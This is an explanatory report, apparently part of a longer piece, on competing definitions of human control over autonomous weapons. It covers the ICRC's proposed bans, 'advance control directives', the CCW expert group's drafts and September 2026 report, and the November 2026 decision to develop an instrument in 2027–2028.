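Other governments and organisations use different words for the human role. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon live or setting limits on its operation beforehand. The principles NATO members adopted in 2021 cover all military AI. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", clear human responsibility, and a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

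The phrase "meaningful human control" spread after 2013 through the work of Article 36, a British group named after the rule on weapons reviews. The Red Cross and many governments that want a treaty now use it or a similar phrase. Austria told other governments in September 2026 that humans "must always remain in control" of autonomous weapons. Russia also accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting.

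| Who | Wording | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | What is appropriate, and whether judgement before launch is enough |
| Britain | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | When a weapon needs live supervision |
| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Whether a weapon may select its own targets |
| Red Cross | "Meaningful human control" | What is meaningful, though it also proposes specific bans |
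| Russia | Human control in forms that states choose | Nearly everything |

Neither "control" nor "judgment" settles whether the commander in the wooded valley may send an aircraft to search 4 square kilometres for half an hour, though "control" sounds stricter. The specific limits that the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes are more useful. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. It also asks for other autonomous weapons to be restricted to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

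The second restriction excludes objects that are military targets only because of how someone is using them. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A rocket launcher, by contrast, remains a military target throughout a half-hour search. Under this rule, the gas station in Zaporizhzhia would be off limits to an autonomous weapon even if an army were using its fuel.

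The ICRC defends the ban on targeting people partly because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, criminals or terrorists would acquire them. The ban would deprive some forces of a weapon they consider useful, but an inspector could apply it by checking a drone's list of target classes, without deciding what counts as "meaningful" human control.

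### Control through advance instructions

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the expert group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked governments whether the rules should require direct human control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or accept that in some situations people can exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target.

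The Australian researcher Kate Devitt developed the second idea in 2023 under the name "advance control directives". She modelled these on the advance care directive, in which patients write down which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide. A commander would similarly authorise a weapon's actions beforehand, for situations that develop too fast for a person to follow or too slowly for anyone to keep paying attention.

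For the wooded valley, such an instruction might allow attacks on launchers inside the box between noon and 12:30, but not within 200 metres of a building. It might also require the aircraft to leave if it counts more than 20 civilian vehicles. At a false match rate of 2%, this limit would keep the expected number of false matches at 0.4 or less. The commander could discuss these terms with a lawyer, and investigators could later see from the written instruction who had accepted which risk.

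One weakness of the comparison with medicine is that patients accept risks to their own bodies, whereas commanders accept them on behalf of lorry drivers who have no say. Advance instructions also work only for situations that someone thought of and that the weapon can recognise. An aircraft that can't see vehicles under trees, for example, will undercount them and carry on.

The duty to call off an attack raises a further difficulty, because without a working link and someone watching, nobody who could act on a change at the target would know about it. In the case of the drone swarm whose target, a tank formation, has scattered, it is unclear, according to Just Security, whether the commander would be responsible if the swarm then broke the law. A good instruction would tell the swarm to stop once the formation has broken up.

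The term "advance control" therefore describes well what a commander does with a weapon that searches a small, well-known area for a few minutes. It becomes much less convincing as the area grows and the search lasts longer.

### The Geneva draft

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. By December 2025 the expert group had provisionally agreed on a draft, with the usual condition that no part was final until the whole text was agreed. The draft's central requirement was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", so that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law.

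The draft listed measures for putting this into practice:

- Commanders limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without a person, including by learning during the mission.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
- Forces keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

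These measures treat advance instructions as part of control. Although the draft deals with weapons that engage targets, the measures also affect routing, because a route planner that left the perimeter to avoid a radar would break the limit on area. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on the last day of the experts' talks that one paragraph of the final text did not rule out autonomous navigation or self-protection within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand. Under this reading, the in-flight route changes described earlier would be allowed if they stayed within those parameters.

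Governments also argued about which weapons to include. SIPRI reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", while most states wanted to delete it. In den Bosch put on record that the agreed description depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. A drone that can select and engage targets by itself would therefore seem to be covered even if its crew always asks an operator first. Under the American approach, however, such a restriction can keep a weapon in the semi-autonomous category.

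### The experts' report of 4 September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus. The official date was 4 September 2026, but the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September because the chair had "stopped the clock". The transcripts suggest that by then the key phrase had become "control and human judgment", without "context-appropriate" before it.

States reached agreement by weakening the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among those that insisted on weakening it.

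| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final report, according to Human Rights Watch |
|---|---|---|
| Development | States must take the rules into account in design and development | No references to design and development |
| Scope | International law in general | Only international humanitarian law, the law of war |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |
| Technical standards | Weapons must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | No references to these qualities |

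The last deletion may matter most in practice. Article 51 still requires attackers to be able to limit a weapon's effects, which they can't do if they can't predict its behaviour. But this duty is general, so each army decides how much testing is enough, without an explicit standard that reviewers could measure against. Removing design and development from the text has a similar effect, because developers set the threshold and choose the training pictures months before a commander sees the weapon.

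Human Rights Watch still considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiations, because it affirms the need for human control and judgement and restricts systems that cannot comply with the law. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but also wanted to move on to a treaty. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and did not require constant human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

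### The November decision

The convention's parties met in November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. The UN General Assembly had already called on the parties to complete the experts' text "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

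Any country can block a decision under the consensus rule, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). JURIST reports that the United States favoured non-binding norms and that Russia raised procedural objections. On 21 November the parties agreed, as a compromise, that the expert group will develop an international instrument in 2027 and 2028 and that governments will decide only afterwards whether it is legally binding.

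Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The new mandate goes further than the last one, under which the experts only had to formulate elements of a possible agreement. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty, and campaigners complained of two more years of delay.

The dispute is largely about whether existing law is enough. Russia argues that the law of war already applies fully to weapons with AI, and that such weapons could reduce the harm of war. The law does apply fully, but its general duties don't set a maximum search time or area, or a required level of testing. Two armies could read Article 57 in good faith, and one could limit a weapon's search to ten minutes while the other allowed nine hours. Supporters of a treaty want common rules on these matters.

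A treaty would not bind countries that refuse to join it. After talks under the same convention failed to produce a ban on anti-personnel mines, a group of governments negotiated one separately in 1997, and the United States and Russia did not join. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons face a similar choice if talks over the next two years fail. They could accept a weaker text that the main military powers might follow, or write a stricter one without those powers.
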